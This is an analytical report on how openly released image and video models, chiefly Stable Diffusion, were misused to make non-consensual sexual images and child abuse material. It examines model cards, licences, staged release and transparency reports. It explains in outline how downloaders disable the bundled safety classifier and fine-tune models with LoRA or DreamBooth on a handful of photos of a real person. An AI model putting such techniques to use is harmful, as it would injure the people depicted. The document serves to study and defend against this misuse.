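# Misuse of openly released generative models by third parties, and the limits of what developers can disclose, foresee and control

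## What a developer gives away when it releases model weights

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text, sound or video on request. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. People use downloaded image models for animation, advertising, architecture and a lot of amateur art. Some use them to make sexual images of women they know, or of children.

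Research on this misuse often refers to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, and to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Much of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, an image model that the London company Stability AI and several partners released in August 2022. They published it with a model card, a short document describing its intended uses, performance, limits and risks. After the release, other people ran and altered the model where its developers could not monitor them.

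### What is in the file

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model that generates images from a text description, called a prompt. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that training adds noise to an image and the model learns to remove it, guided by the text.

In outline, a round of training starts with an encoder compressing an image from a large captioned collection. According to the model card for version 2.1 on Microsoft Azure, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four values for every remaining point, so a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. A second program turns the caption into numbers. The training software then adds random noise to the compressed image, and the main network estimates that noise from the noisy image and the caption. If the estimate is off, the software adjusts the network's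 internal settings to make the next estimate slightly better. It repeats this process across the whole collection.

To make a new picture, the software runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise and the user's prompt. The network removes some of the noise at each step, and a decoder expands the result to full size.

The weights are the model's internal settings. Stability AI (2023) explained in a submission to a United States Senate subcommittee that they determine how closely the small units of the network connect to one another. What the model has learned about fur, water or the human body is spread across the weights, not stored as a folder of pictures that an engineer could search and delete from. The model can also combine things it learned separately, as in the submission's image of an astronaut riding a pink horse. Someone can use the same ability to make an image of a real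 person in a scene that never took place.

Producing a model's weights takes far more computing than using them. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports that training took about a month on a cluster of 4,000 specialised processors, while a home graphics card can run the finished model and produce an image in a few seconds. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the result as "a single file" of a few gigabytes. Anyone who downloads that file gets the product of that training for free and can run it offline.

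Anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on new examples. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who trains a model on images of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on file, called an adapter.

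LoRA reduces how many numbers need training. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid of weights, W, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 1,000 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Only the 16,000 numbers in A and B need training. Hawkins and colleagues found that training an adapter to depict a particular person can take as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

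An adapter works only when loaded with the original model, so every adapter in circulation depends on a file that a developer chose to publish. A "derivative model" is any model or adapter that someone other than the original developer made from a released model.

### Hosted access and open-weight release

Hosted access means using a model on the developer's own servers. An open-weight release means publishing the weights for download, whatever the licence says. In practice, the two differ in what the developer and others can do afterwards.

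| | Hosted access | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompts? | The developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can block a request? | The developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can update the model? | The developer, for all users at once | Each holder, for that copy only; the developer can publish a new version |
| Who can withdraw it? | The developer | Nobody, once copies have spread; a hosting platform can remove the copy on its site |

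OpenAI released its image model DALL-E 2 as a hosted service four months before Stable Diffusion came out. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the safeguards that OpenAI reported. The company filtered explicit images out of the training data, blocked prompts with explicit content or celebrity names, and screened the generated images. Users had to register, OpenAI could suspend suspicious accounts, and it kept changing the system as problems came up.

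Researchers later generated some explicit images despite these barriers, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of particular people at scale. OpenAI's filters are probably only part of the reason, because from late August 2022 anyone who wanted to make such images had an easier tool. Of the measures listed, only the filtering of training data would have stayed with the model if people had been able to download it.

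Stability AI packaged Stable Diffusion with a safety classifier, a second program that checks finished images, and noted in its release post that users could readily adjust it. Kamachee and colleagues report that anyone who had downloaded the system could trivially disable the classifier. They also consider usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version*, people could pay to use Stable Diffusion online with content filters, or download it for free and run it without them.

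Stability AI still uses different safeguards for its hosted services and its released weights. According to its safety page, *Stable Safety*, it filters prompts and outputs in its hosted applications and programming interface. For released weights, it relies on its licence and on filtering the training data. It says this filtering applies to versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which excludes the original 2022 Stable Diffusion, developed jointly with others.

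A less obvious loss is the ability to update the model for everyone. A developer can fix a fault in a hosted model for all its users overnight. After an open-weight release, it can publish a better version but can't make people switch, and many do not. When Hawkins and colleagues checked around the start of 2025, Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing models. Stability AI had released three newer generations by then. Some of those downloads were automated, so the figure is not a count of people, but it does show that the old version was in heavy use.

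Runway, a video-software company that had taken part in the original work, posted the weights of version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. In the discussion *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, announced that Stability AI had requested a takedown and called the model a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied there that no breach had occurred, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

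Its legal position may have been weak in any case. One commenter quoted the licence on the earlier weights, which grants recipients a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy and redistribute the model and anything derived from it, subject to the licence's terms. No court ruled on the point. Another commenter joked about downloading the file during the argument, and a successful takedown would not have recovered copies that people had already downloaded.

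Open weights let independent researchers look for faults that a developer missed or kept quiet about. Users also have good reasons to want a model whose use its developer cannot monitor. Stability AI's Senate submission gives the example of a regulated bank that needs to adapt a model without exposing customers' data to an outside supplier. But the same privacy prevents the developer from seeing an abuser's prompts.

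### From the dataset to the person in the picture

A finished image depends on several parties besides the model's developer. Stability AI's submission lists seven kinds of parties involved in AI: compute providers, dataset aggregators, model developers, service providers, application developers, users, and platforms that spread the output. It concludes that AI has no single "gatekeeper". The list omits the sites that distribute weights and the people shown in the images.

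Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and hosting platforms as the bottlenecks in the chain that produces sexual deepfakes. A developer's model reaches a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Modifiers download it, fine-tune it and upload the result, which others may modify again. App makers then build services on these derivative models, including applications that "undress" a photograph, so users need no technical skill. Those who have the skill can skip the app and work from the downloaded files. This account is compatible with Stability AI's point, since a chain can have a few bottlenecks without having a single gatekeeper.

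What each party knows about the others is patchy:

- The dataset maker knows how it gathered the material, but in a collection of billions of images it cannot know each one. LAION, the German non-profit behind Stable Diffusion's training data, worked with the model's developers. A dataset maker that simply posts its collection online may never learn who trained on it.
- The developer knows how it trained the model. It can look up public download figures and the derivative models that people choose to post, but it sees nothing of what happens on a private copy.
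- The hosting platform has the uploader's account, the file, its description and its download count. It can see more when people train adapters or post images on the site itself. Once a file has left the site, the platform is as blind as the developer.
- A modifier who trains an adapter on somebody's photographs knows exactly whom it depicts. After uploading it, the modifier has no say in who uses it or how.
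- The app maker is in a position to see what customers upload and what comes out. The developer may have no idea that the app runs on its model.
- The user knows the purpose and the target, and may neither know nor care which model does the work.

The person depicted has not agreed to any of this and may not find out until the images are in circulation. Hawkins and colleagues examined 2,000 downloadable models of identifiable people and found no suggestion that the subjects had consented. The people in their wider collection ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Kamachee and colleagues explain that so many people became possible targets because methods that appeared within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release needed only a handful of ordinary photographs, like those in a school yearbook or on a social media page. A licence is an agreement between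 the developer and the person who downloads the model, and a model card is written for people who might run it, so neither gives the person depicted a way to consent or refuse.

### Stable Diffusion from 2022 to 2026

Several organisations contributed to the first Stable Diffusion. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, building on earlier research at CompVis, a university group that had moved from Heidelberg to Munich. LAION provided the data, and the research collective EleutherAI gave support. Stability AI contributed computing power and some of its researchers, and Hugging Face hosted the weights.

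According to ActuIA, Stability AI announced access to Stable Diffusion for about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to the public on 22 August. More than 10,000 testers had already tried it through a Discord server, where by the company's count they were making 1.7 million images a day. Stability AI could still observe use at that stage, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the testing had looked for risks of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

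Because authorship was shared, it is somewhat unclear who is responsible for version 1. Stability AI's launch announcement mentioned "our collaborators", and later press text, reprinted by Geeky Gadgets, describes the company as "co-launching" that version and lending its computing cluster. According to the same text, Stability AI entirely funded and developed version 2. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, from November 2022, describes Rombach as a Stability AI employee leading the next models.

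The developer filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2. Fortune (2022) reported that it had become harder to generate explicit images and pictures of celebrities, and that the changes were controversial among users.

SDXL 1.0 followed on 26 July 2023, with a base model of 3.5 billion parameters (the weights and a smaller set of similar settings). People could download the weights or use the model through Stability AI's own services. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI launches text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL 1.0* (2023) reported that it was also available on Amazon's cloud. Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0* promoted fine-tuning as "easier than ever" and mentioned custom LoRAs. By this point, at the latest, modification by strangers was a selling point, and the company could hardly have been surprised by it.

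The next open release, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, came in June 2024 and disappointed users. According to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases next-gen open-source Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024), Stability AI conceded that the model had not fully met its standards. The company released version 3.5 on 22 October. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* again advertised the models as highly customizable and able to run on consumer hardware. The European Open Source AI Index lists the large version of 3.5 as the latest model in the series.

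Stability AI has changed more than the files it released. Emad Mostaque, who signed the Senate submission as chief executive, has left, and Prem Akkaraju has held the post since June 2024. In August 2026 the company announced $76 million in new capital from investors that included Universal Music, Warner Music, Sony Music and the games publisher Electronic Arts (Stability AI, 2026). It now describes itself as a maker of AI products for professionals in music, gaming and entertainment. Dina (2026), in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*, calls this a narrower brief than the one it once had. The company's homepage leads with audio tools and presents Stability AI as an "enterprise-ready creative partner". It still offers open weights for its Stable Audio 3.0 music models, which were trained on licensed recordings.

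Other developers now lead in open-weight image models. *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a six-billion-parameter design model from China's Ant Group topped the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking of open-weight text-to-image models in late November 2026. The model was released under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. Two months earlier, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) reported on an Alibaba model that makes high-quality images on a home graphics card in under 30 seconds.

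In August 2022 Stability AI told people downloading its model that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility" and asked them to read the model card for the model's limitations. Once they had the weights, the company would have no practical control over what they did with them. This raises the question of whether a developer that can no longer control how its model is used fulfills its duty by publishing the risks.

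## What model cards and licences said would happen

The documents that come with a model contain forecasts. A developer that lists forbidden uses is partly predicting what people will try, and a list of the model's weaknesses is a prediction of what they will fail to do with it. The forecasts for Stable Diffusion date from August 2022, so there are now four years of events to check them against.

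A developer might foresee four different things about misuse:

- the kind of misuse, such as sexual images of real people
- its scale, meaning how many images and how many victims
- the technique people will use to get the model to do it
- the person who will do it

Developers can foresee some misuses but not others. A bank knows that some customers will commit fraud, and it can use past years to estimate how many, but it doesn't know which customers will do it or what trick they will try next.

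### The first Stable Diffusion documents

Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser wrote the model card for the first weights, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The misuses it lists include demeaning images of people, discriminatory content, impersonation without consent, disinformation, extreme violence and breaches of copyright. The list does not mention children. It does include "sexual content without consent of the people who might see it". Read literally, this item concerns only the viewer's consent, so it covers someone who sends unwanted pornography to a colleague, but not someone who makes pornography of a colleague and shows it to willing friends. The item on impersonation comes closer to covering the second case.

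Most of the list of misuses in the Stable Diffusion model card came from the card for DALL-E Mini, an earlier image model. A note above the list acknowledges this and says the section applies "in the same way" to Stable Diffusion. These kinds of misuse were evidently familiar by August 2022. Because the text was borrowed, it didn't cover what people might do with Stable Diffusion's own weights, for example by fine-tuning them.

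Stability AI's launch announcement also focused on the user, describing the safety classifier as a way to remove images "that may not be desired by the model user". In both documents, the warnings about sexual content mainly protect the person viewing the image, while the person depicted has to rely on the line about impersonation.

Rombach and Esser also listed the model's weaknesses. It could not write legible text, it fell short of perfect photorealism, and it might not generate faces and people properly. The list fairly described the model at release, but a reader could easily take it as reassurance about fake images of real people. It also applied only to the unmodified model, and other people could remove some of the weaknesses with further training.

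The card was more direct about the training data, warning that LAION-5B contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use" without additional safety mechanisms. This was probably the most useful warning in the document, since a careful reader could infer from it that the model had learned from sexual images. But adding safeguards was left to each downloader, and people who wanted sexual images had no reason to add them.

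The documents were also inconsistent about what the model was for. The card described it as intended "for research purposes only", while the licence and the launch announcement allowed commercial use. The project's code history shows how this happened. Before the public release, according to the project's introductory page, the developers gave the weights only to academic researchers who asked, "to prevent misuse and harm". The terms at that stage forbade recipients to pass the weights on without the authors' consent. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced those terms with the open licence. The new text advised against using the weights in products without further safety measures, and still described research on safe deployment as "an ongoing effort".

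The developers dropped a restriction on who could have the weights before they had solved the problem that justified it. In their defence, the earlier page had announced a more permissive release, and the restriction was already failing. The weights had leaked online a few days before the official release date, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*.

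CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (2022) bans eleven uses. Some are relevant to fake images of people: breaking any applicable law, exploiting or harming minors, spreading false information to harm others, and defaming or harassing people. Others are unexpected in the licence of an image generator, such as giving medical advice or predicting who will commit a crime.

They are there because the developers adapted a more general licence from BigScience, a research collaboration on large language models. The version that BigScience (2022) had issued four days earlier also banned publishing machine-made content without saying that a machine had made it, and impersonating people without their consent, such as through deepfakes. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes this family of licences, confirms that the Stable Diffusion version leaves out both bans. It describes that version as designed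 for text-to-image models.

The licence kept its ban on interpreting medical results but dropped its ban on deepfakes. The RAIL Initiative gives no reason, though it may have been concerned that a ban on every unauthorised likeness might also cover political satire. Someone who made non-consensual intimate images could still breach the licence by breaking a law or harassing the victim. But without the deepfake clause, a man who made such images of a neighbour and kept them to himself, in a place with no law against it, could more easily argue that he had harassed nobody and so had not breached the licence.

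### What OpenAI had prepared for

OpenAI published its work on DALL-E 2 in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the technical paper on the model, states that any assessment of risk should take account of the training data, the guardrails, the setting and "who will have access". OpenAI put its own assessment in a separate document, where it warned that without enough guardrails people could use such models for "deceptive and otherwise harmful content", according to a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises OpenAI's concern in that document about harassment, especially through inpainting, which replaces part of a real photograph with generated material.

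These forecasts of the kind of misuse aren't much better than the Stable Diffusion card's, but OpenAI acted on them. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), the company invited 23 outside researchers in February, before the launch, to look for flaws. One of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, and OpenAI took it. About 400 people had access at first, none of them for commercial purposes. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that the company started small because "there's a lot you can't predict".

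*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had created more than 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images were violations, and the company deactivated the accounts responsible. It had also asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces.

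The most technical safeguard was filtering the training data. OpenAI explained its method in mid-2022. Staff trained a classifier on a few hundred examples of images that did and did not belong to a forbidden category. They then looked for images the classifier was likely to get wrong, had people label them, and retrained it. When they ran it over the whole dataset, they set it to remove too much rather than too little.

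To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when asked for it. The filter also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man", so OpenAI gave some of the remaining images extra weight to correct the balance. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

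Content restrictions also affected ordinary users. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) describes how its author got access to DALL-E 2 in July 2022 and tried a prompt based on a famous painter's work. Instead of pictures, the system returned a warning with eleven forbidden categories, including harassment, sexual content and deception, and a threat to suspend the account. The author complains that the warning gave no usable guidance on what was wrong with the prompt.

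OpenAI kept adjusting these rules. It at first rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces, then began accepting them in September 2022, saying it had built new ways to detect misuse (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces*, 2022). OpenAI could have reversed the decision if it went badly.

Casper and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk document for DALL-E 2 for giving only a "cursory mention" to the possibility that others would copy the model. That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI also recognised, in a sentence quoted by Vox, that its demonstration could lead others to invest more in similar technology. But OpenAI had no way to prevent this just by recognising it. According to Casper and colleagues, Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 had been a principal source of inspiration for Stable Diffusion.

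### How the forecasts held up

The Stable Diffusion documents were broadly right about the kind of misuse that would follow. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022), is dated 24 August 2022, two days after the public release. Its machine-written summary describes fake nude images of celebrities and Reddit's bans on groups that shared such content. Casper and colleagues described the same bans that autumn.

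The misuse of people's likenesses should not have surprised anyone in the field. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2023) cites both OpenAI's risk document and a 2022 paper by Rombach and colleagues in its entry on reproducing a person's likeness. The model card listed sexual content and impersonation, but not the combination of the two, sexual images of real people who had not agreed to them, which became one of the main abuses.

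The card, the announcement and the licence contain no estimate of how many people might misuse the model, or how often. A rough estimate was possible. OpenAI's figures from May imply that reviewers confirmed violations in at most about 0.015% of the images that users downloaded or shared. Stability AI's testers were making 1.7 million images a day before the release. At OpenAI's maximum rate, that would mean about 250 violations of all kinds a day.

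This is a rough estimate. OpenAI's users were a selected group working behind filters, so people with the weights on their own computers might well have a higher rate. They would also soon outnumber the testers. Even so, Stability AI could have predicted from this estimate that there would be more than a few isolated cases.

The technique is harder to judge. At first, according to Kamachee and colleagues, people who misused Stable Diffusion for NCII mostly targeted celebrities. A model can best depict people whose captioned photographs appear often in its training data. DreamBooth, released in September 2022, removed this limit. It fine-tunes a model on three to five pictures of a subject and links them to a distinctive label, which the user can then include in a prompt to put the subject in a new scene. Many people used the method for harmless things, and the subject can be a dog or a teapot,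 but it can also be a classmate.

None of the August documents described this method, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to, since the tool came out the following month. But the general possibility was already known. OpenAI had explained that it preferred to filter too much because it could later fine-tune a model "to teach it new things", whereas making a model forget was much harder. The Stable Diffusion licence lists fine-tuning among the uses it covers.

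The developers knew that strangers would train the model on new material and that some people would want to impersonate others. From this, they could easily have foreseen that someone would train the model on a particular person's face. They may not have been able to predict how few photographs this would take, how soon it would happen, or how quickly it would stop requiring any skill. By the autumn, as Casper and colleagues pointed out, people could use DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion without knowing how to code.

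The developers had little chance of knowing who would misuse their models. A copy of CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* shows that people who downloaded the weights from Hugging Face had to tick a box accepting the licence, and agreed that the site could share their email address and username with the authors. A list of these users would show who had the weights but not why they wanted them, and it would leave out anyone who got a copy elsewhere.

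OpenAI couldn't identify in advance who would misuse its model either. It didn't need to predict DreamBooth, because outsiders couldn't fine-tune the model, and it could respond to other problems it hadn't foreseen as they arose. A developer that releases weights loses most of its ability to respond later, so it depends much more on anticipating the right problems before release.

### How a licence follows the model

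The licence was the only document that the developers designed to keep applying after users downloaded the model. Stability AI (2023) told the United States Congress that use of Stable Diffusion was subject to "our ethical use license".

Suppose Anna downloads Stable Diffusion, fine-tunes it on landscape paintings and uploads the result. She must give anyone who takes her model a copy of the licence, mark the files she changed, and include the eleven use restrictions in her own terms as an enforceable provision. If Ben then builds a paid app on Anna's model, he can set his own prices and conditions, but he must impose the same restrictions on his customers. The RAIL Initiative compares this requirement to copyleft, the open-source practice of requiring people who share a modified program to keep it under the same terms. The licence also counts a new model trained to imitate the original's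 output as a derivative.

The licence's restrictions reach later users only if everyone who passes on the model passes them on too. A distributor who leaves them out has breached the licence, but their customers may never learn that it exists. Even when everyone complies, the final user has only promised not to do certain things.

To enforce that promise, the licensor would have to discover the misuse, which usually takes place on a private computer, and identify the person responsible. It would then have to show that this person used Stable Diffusion or a derivative of it, that what they did falls under one of the eleven bans, and that it is the right party to bring the claim. A defendant could dispute Stability AI's right to do so, because the copyright line at the top of the licence names only Rombach, Esser and "contributors". Stability AI could still make a reasonable case, since the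 CompVis text defines the licensor broadly enough to include those who distribute the model, and the RAIL Initiative lists Stability AI and CompVis as the bodies that govern the licence.

Enforcing the licence could gain a developer little. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critical essay on the licence, points out that lawyers cost money and can win only what the defendant can give. Against many offenders, that might be only a court-backed promise to stop. The essay doesn't conclude that such terms are worthless. A restrictive licence at least withholds the formal permission that a standard open-source licence such as MIT gives to would-be abusers.

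The RAIL Initiative suggests that licensors first contact the user or ask the hosting platform to remove the model, and go to court only in exceptional cases. The examples in its guidance are hypothetical, and two of the three involve a derivative model posted on a public platform. A licence seems most likely to help in such cases, because the file is visible, the platform can remove it, and the licensor need not prove what anyone did in private. Licensors could also realistically sue a company with customers and assets, but not an anonymous person who downloads a file and never uploads anything.

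Paragraph 7 of the licence also reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise" and to update it electronically. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a commentary on the parent licence, cites the same paragraph as a means of enforcement. Remote restriction could work for a service that stays connected to the licensor, but it has no effect on a copy of Stable Diffusion that runs offline.

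Paragraph 7 also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. The drafters intended this for serious failures, where an old version might cause harm that a new one would fix. According to the RAIL Initiative, some users objected that the clause could oblige them to switch to a newer model even when it was worse, and a later variant of the licence dropped it. Version 1.5 remained in heavy use, which suggests that the clause had little effect.

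It is unclear whether Stability AI has ever enforced the use restrictions against someone who downloaded the weights. Its brief dispute with Runway in October 2022 was over the right to publish version 1.5, not over misuse. The RAIL Initiative considers the restrictions a deterrent even when nobody enforces them, because enforcement remains possible, but it accepts that their "mere presence" might not be enough for openly released models.

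Stability AI's later terms name NCII, which its first licence covered only indirectly. Kamachee and colleagues found that the licence terms for two of its video models, Stable Video Diffusion and Stable Virtual Camera, each contain two sections prohibiting it. This should make it easier for a hosting platform to decide that an uploaded derivative breaks the rules, though it doesn't make private users any easier to find.

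### What the makers of ten video models disclosed

By 2025, developers of video models had three years of experience with image models to draw on, so any improvement in how well release documents forecast misuse should have appeared by then. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences of ten popular open-weight video models, which they had identified in October 2025 partly by downloads on Hugging Face. They looked for filtering of sexual training data, safeguards added after training, tests of whether the model could produce sexual content, a staged release, and terms on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They also asked all the developers for comment and further information.

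None of the developers mentioned a staged release or safeguards added after training, such as unlearning, which alters a trained model to suppress something it has learned. The table gives the results for the other three measures.

| Model | Filtering of sexual training data | Tests for sexual content | NCII in the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence | No mention | No mention |
| Stable Video Diffusion | No mention | No mention | Two sections |
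| HunyuanVideo | No mention | No mention | One bullet point |
| LTX-Video | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| SeedVR2 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| CogVideoX | Unspecified procedure, by email only | Unspecified procedure, by email only | No mention |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | No mention | No mention | Two bullet points |
| Stable Virtual Camera | No mention | No mention | Two sections |
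| Cosmos | No mention | At least a paragraph, including tests for CSAM | One sentence |
| Mochi 1 | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Half of the licences ban NCII, so at least five of the releases came from developers who expected somebody to try to make it. Only one of those five, Cosmos, came with a published account of tests for sexual content. Adding a sentence to a licence takes very little effort and shifts the duty to the user, whereas testing takes time and may produce a result the developer would rather not publish.

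In the Wan report's only sentence on filtering, Alibaba, which makes the model, wrote that it scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. Such a statement can tell an outsider little, because Alibaba did not explain what score led it to remove an image, how much material it removed, or whether anyone checked the result. Kamachee and colleagues asked for details but got no answer. Only the CogVideoX team replied to their letters, writing briefly that it had done some filtering and some testing.

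An empty cell does not prove that a developer did nothing. Kamachee and colleagues looked only at reports available online in English, and several of the models come from companies in countries where English isn't the official language. Some developers may also have tested their models without publishing the results. But someone deciding whether to host one of these models, or to build an app on it, has little more information than the researchers had.

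The most important omission is that none of the ten developers mentioned testing what their model could do after someone had fine-tuned it to produce sexual content. Entering prompts and checking the results is a sensible way to test a hosted model, because a normal user can do little else, but for an open-weight model it leaves out fine-tuning, which is what made DreamBooth so effective. In a more realistic test, the developer would fine-tune its own model as an abuser might, then measure how much effort that took and how well it worked. Kamachee and colleagues note that some developers of open-weight models already do this, though there is little precedent for it.

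A staged release could help with techniques nobody has thought of yet. Before publishing the weights, a developer can offer fine-tuning as a hosted service and watch what people try to train. If Stability AI had done this for a few months in 2022, it might have seen people uploading small sets of photos of one person while it could still change the model or delay the release. The Discord test did not offer this chance because it ended in August and DreamBooth appeared in September.

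## What transparency reports can and cannot count

A model card describes a model at its release. A transparency report comes out later, usually once a year, and describes a company's safety measures over that period, with figures on enforcement. Social media companies such as Facebook and TikTok use these reports to publish counts of rule-breaking posts and government requests for user data. They can count these because the posts and requests pass through their own systems.

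In 2025 Stability AI published a transparency report on its image, video, 3D and audio models, covering April 2024 to April 2025. It gave five figures, all of them about child sexual abuse:

- It detected no CSAM in its training data.
- It tested 100% of its models for the ability to produce such material.
- It found problems in 0% of them.
- It sent 13 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house that passes such reports to the police.
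- It received no user reports of CSAM involving its models.

These figures do not show that people rarely misuse Stability AI's models. The first three come from the company's work on its own data and models, and the fourth comes from its hosted services. The fifth depends on outsiders noticing abuse and knowing whom to tell. The company gave no figure for non-consensual sexual images of adults, although it bans them in the licences of two of its video models.

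### The promise to report

Stability AI had promised to publish this report. In April 2024 it joined Safety by Design, a set of child safety commitments for generative AI run by two non-profits, All Tech Is Human and Thorn, which develops technology against child sexual abuse. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to publishing a transparency report every year from 2025. The two non-profits had recommended a report every three months, according to Portnoff. Civitai agreed to that schedule, while Stability AI, Google, OpenAI and five other companies agreed to report once a year.

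*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports the progress of all eleven member companies for Thorn. A company could answer Thorn's survey, link to a report it had already published, or do both. Companies that answered could also let Thorn compare their answers with their promises and list what they had not yet done. Civitai's list, for example, includes checking whether its way of marking generated images would hold up against people trying to defeat it. Stability AI linked to its own report, and the chapters on training data, testing and content marking contain no such list for it.

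Thorn did not audit anything the companies told it. Nobody outside Stability AI has confirmed its figures, though there is no particular reason to think they are false.

### What Stability AI observed

Stability AI compared "a subset of our current training data" with lists of hashes from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and found no matches. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file, which lets software recognise a known abuse image without anyone looking at it. The company also ran classifiers over its data to remove NSFW images.

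This check is useful for both hosted and downloaded models, because whatever a model doesn't learn in training is missing from every copy. But Stability AI didn't say how large the subset was. Hash matching also finds only images already on the lists. The classifiers might catch others, but Portnoff and Simpson point out, in a note on another company's figures, that a nudity filter is a poor substitute for one designed to find CSAM. Some exploitative images of children contain no nudity.

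The check also covered only "current" data, so its result doesn't apply to the data used to train the 2022 models, which people were still downloading. Not every developer has reported a clean result. Google told Thorn that it had found CSAM while preparing training datasets in 2025.

Even a dataset with no CSAM leaves some risk. Stability AI acknowledged in its commitments that some models can combine what they learned from adult sexual content with what they learned from ordinary pictures of children. It promised to keep the two apart in its training data. A year later, it did not report whether it had done so.

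Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating CSAM, even to test a safety system, so a developer can't stress-test its model by asking for such material. Stability AI therefore used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as an indicator. For Stable Diffusion 3, it also worked with a British law enforcement unit that specialises in online child abuse, and their tests before the release produced no CSAM.

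The company's staff, outside experts and, in one case, this police unit tested models before the public had them. The results are percentages of an unstated number of models, and they omit the number of prompts and the standard for failing. Google, by comparison, told Thorn that it had written more than 19,000 adversarial prompts for its child safety tests and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024.

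The "0%" figure is also ambiguous. Stability AI said that if a test reveals a harmful capability, it trains the model further to remove that capability before release. The figure could therefore mean that every model passed the first time, or that some passed only after further training.

More importantly for open weights, the company described no test of what its models could do after someone else had fine-tuned them. The protections inside the model are fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs", adapters meant to steer it away from harmful content, and people who download the weights can use the same methods to steer it back toward that content.

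**Reports to NCMEC.** On its hosted services, Stability AI checks every uploaded image against a database of known CSAM and rejects any match. It also filters prompts and runs a classifier on images. Moderators review what these tools flag and a sample of what they don't. If the company finds CSAM in a user's account, it reports the material to NCMEC and can warn the user or close the account.

The 13 reports came from this process. The company may file several reports on one user, such as someone who tried to upload more than one image, so the total is not a count of offenders. Reports can also cover images that users uploaded, so it is not a count of generated images either. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Anthropic made 859 reports to NCMEC over roughly the same year, when its models could not produce images and the material had been uploaded by its users.

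A count of reports can be badly misleading. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed about 380,000 reports with a box marked "Generative AI" ticked. None of them concerned AI-generated material, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, though many people took the figure as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had been scanning its training data for known abuse images, and used matching settings so loose that many of the hits were false.

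The form has only one such box, and companies tick it for different reasons. Stability AI has promised to use this label in its reports, but the label alone won't show whether a user tried to generate an image or upload an existing photograph of a real child.

**Reports from users.** Anyone can report suspected misuse to Stability AI, and nobody reported a case involving CSAM. This doesn't show whether such abuse of downloaded copies is rare or common, because a person who makes these images at home won't report himself, and anyone else who finds one can't easily tell which model produced it.

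Stability AI could make this easier by marking the images. Its hosted service attaches a sealed record to each file, naming the model and version that produced it. The company admits that it has not done this for its openly released models, although in 2024 it committed to including such information "by default in any image or video that our models output".

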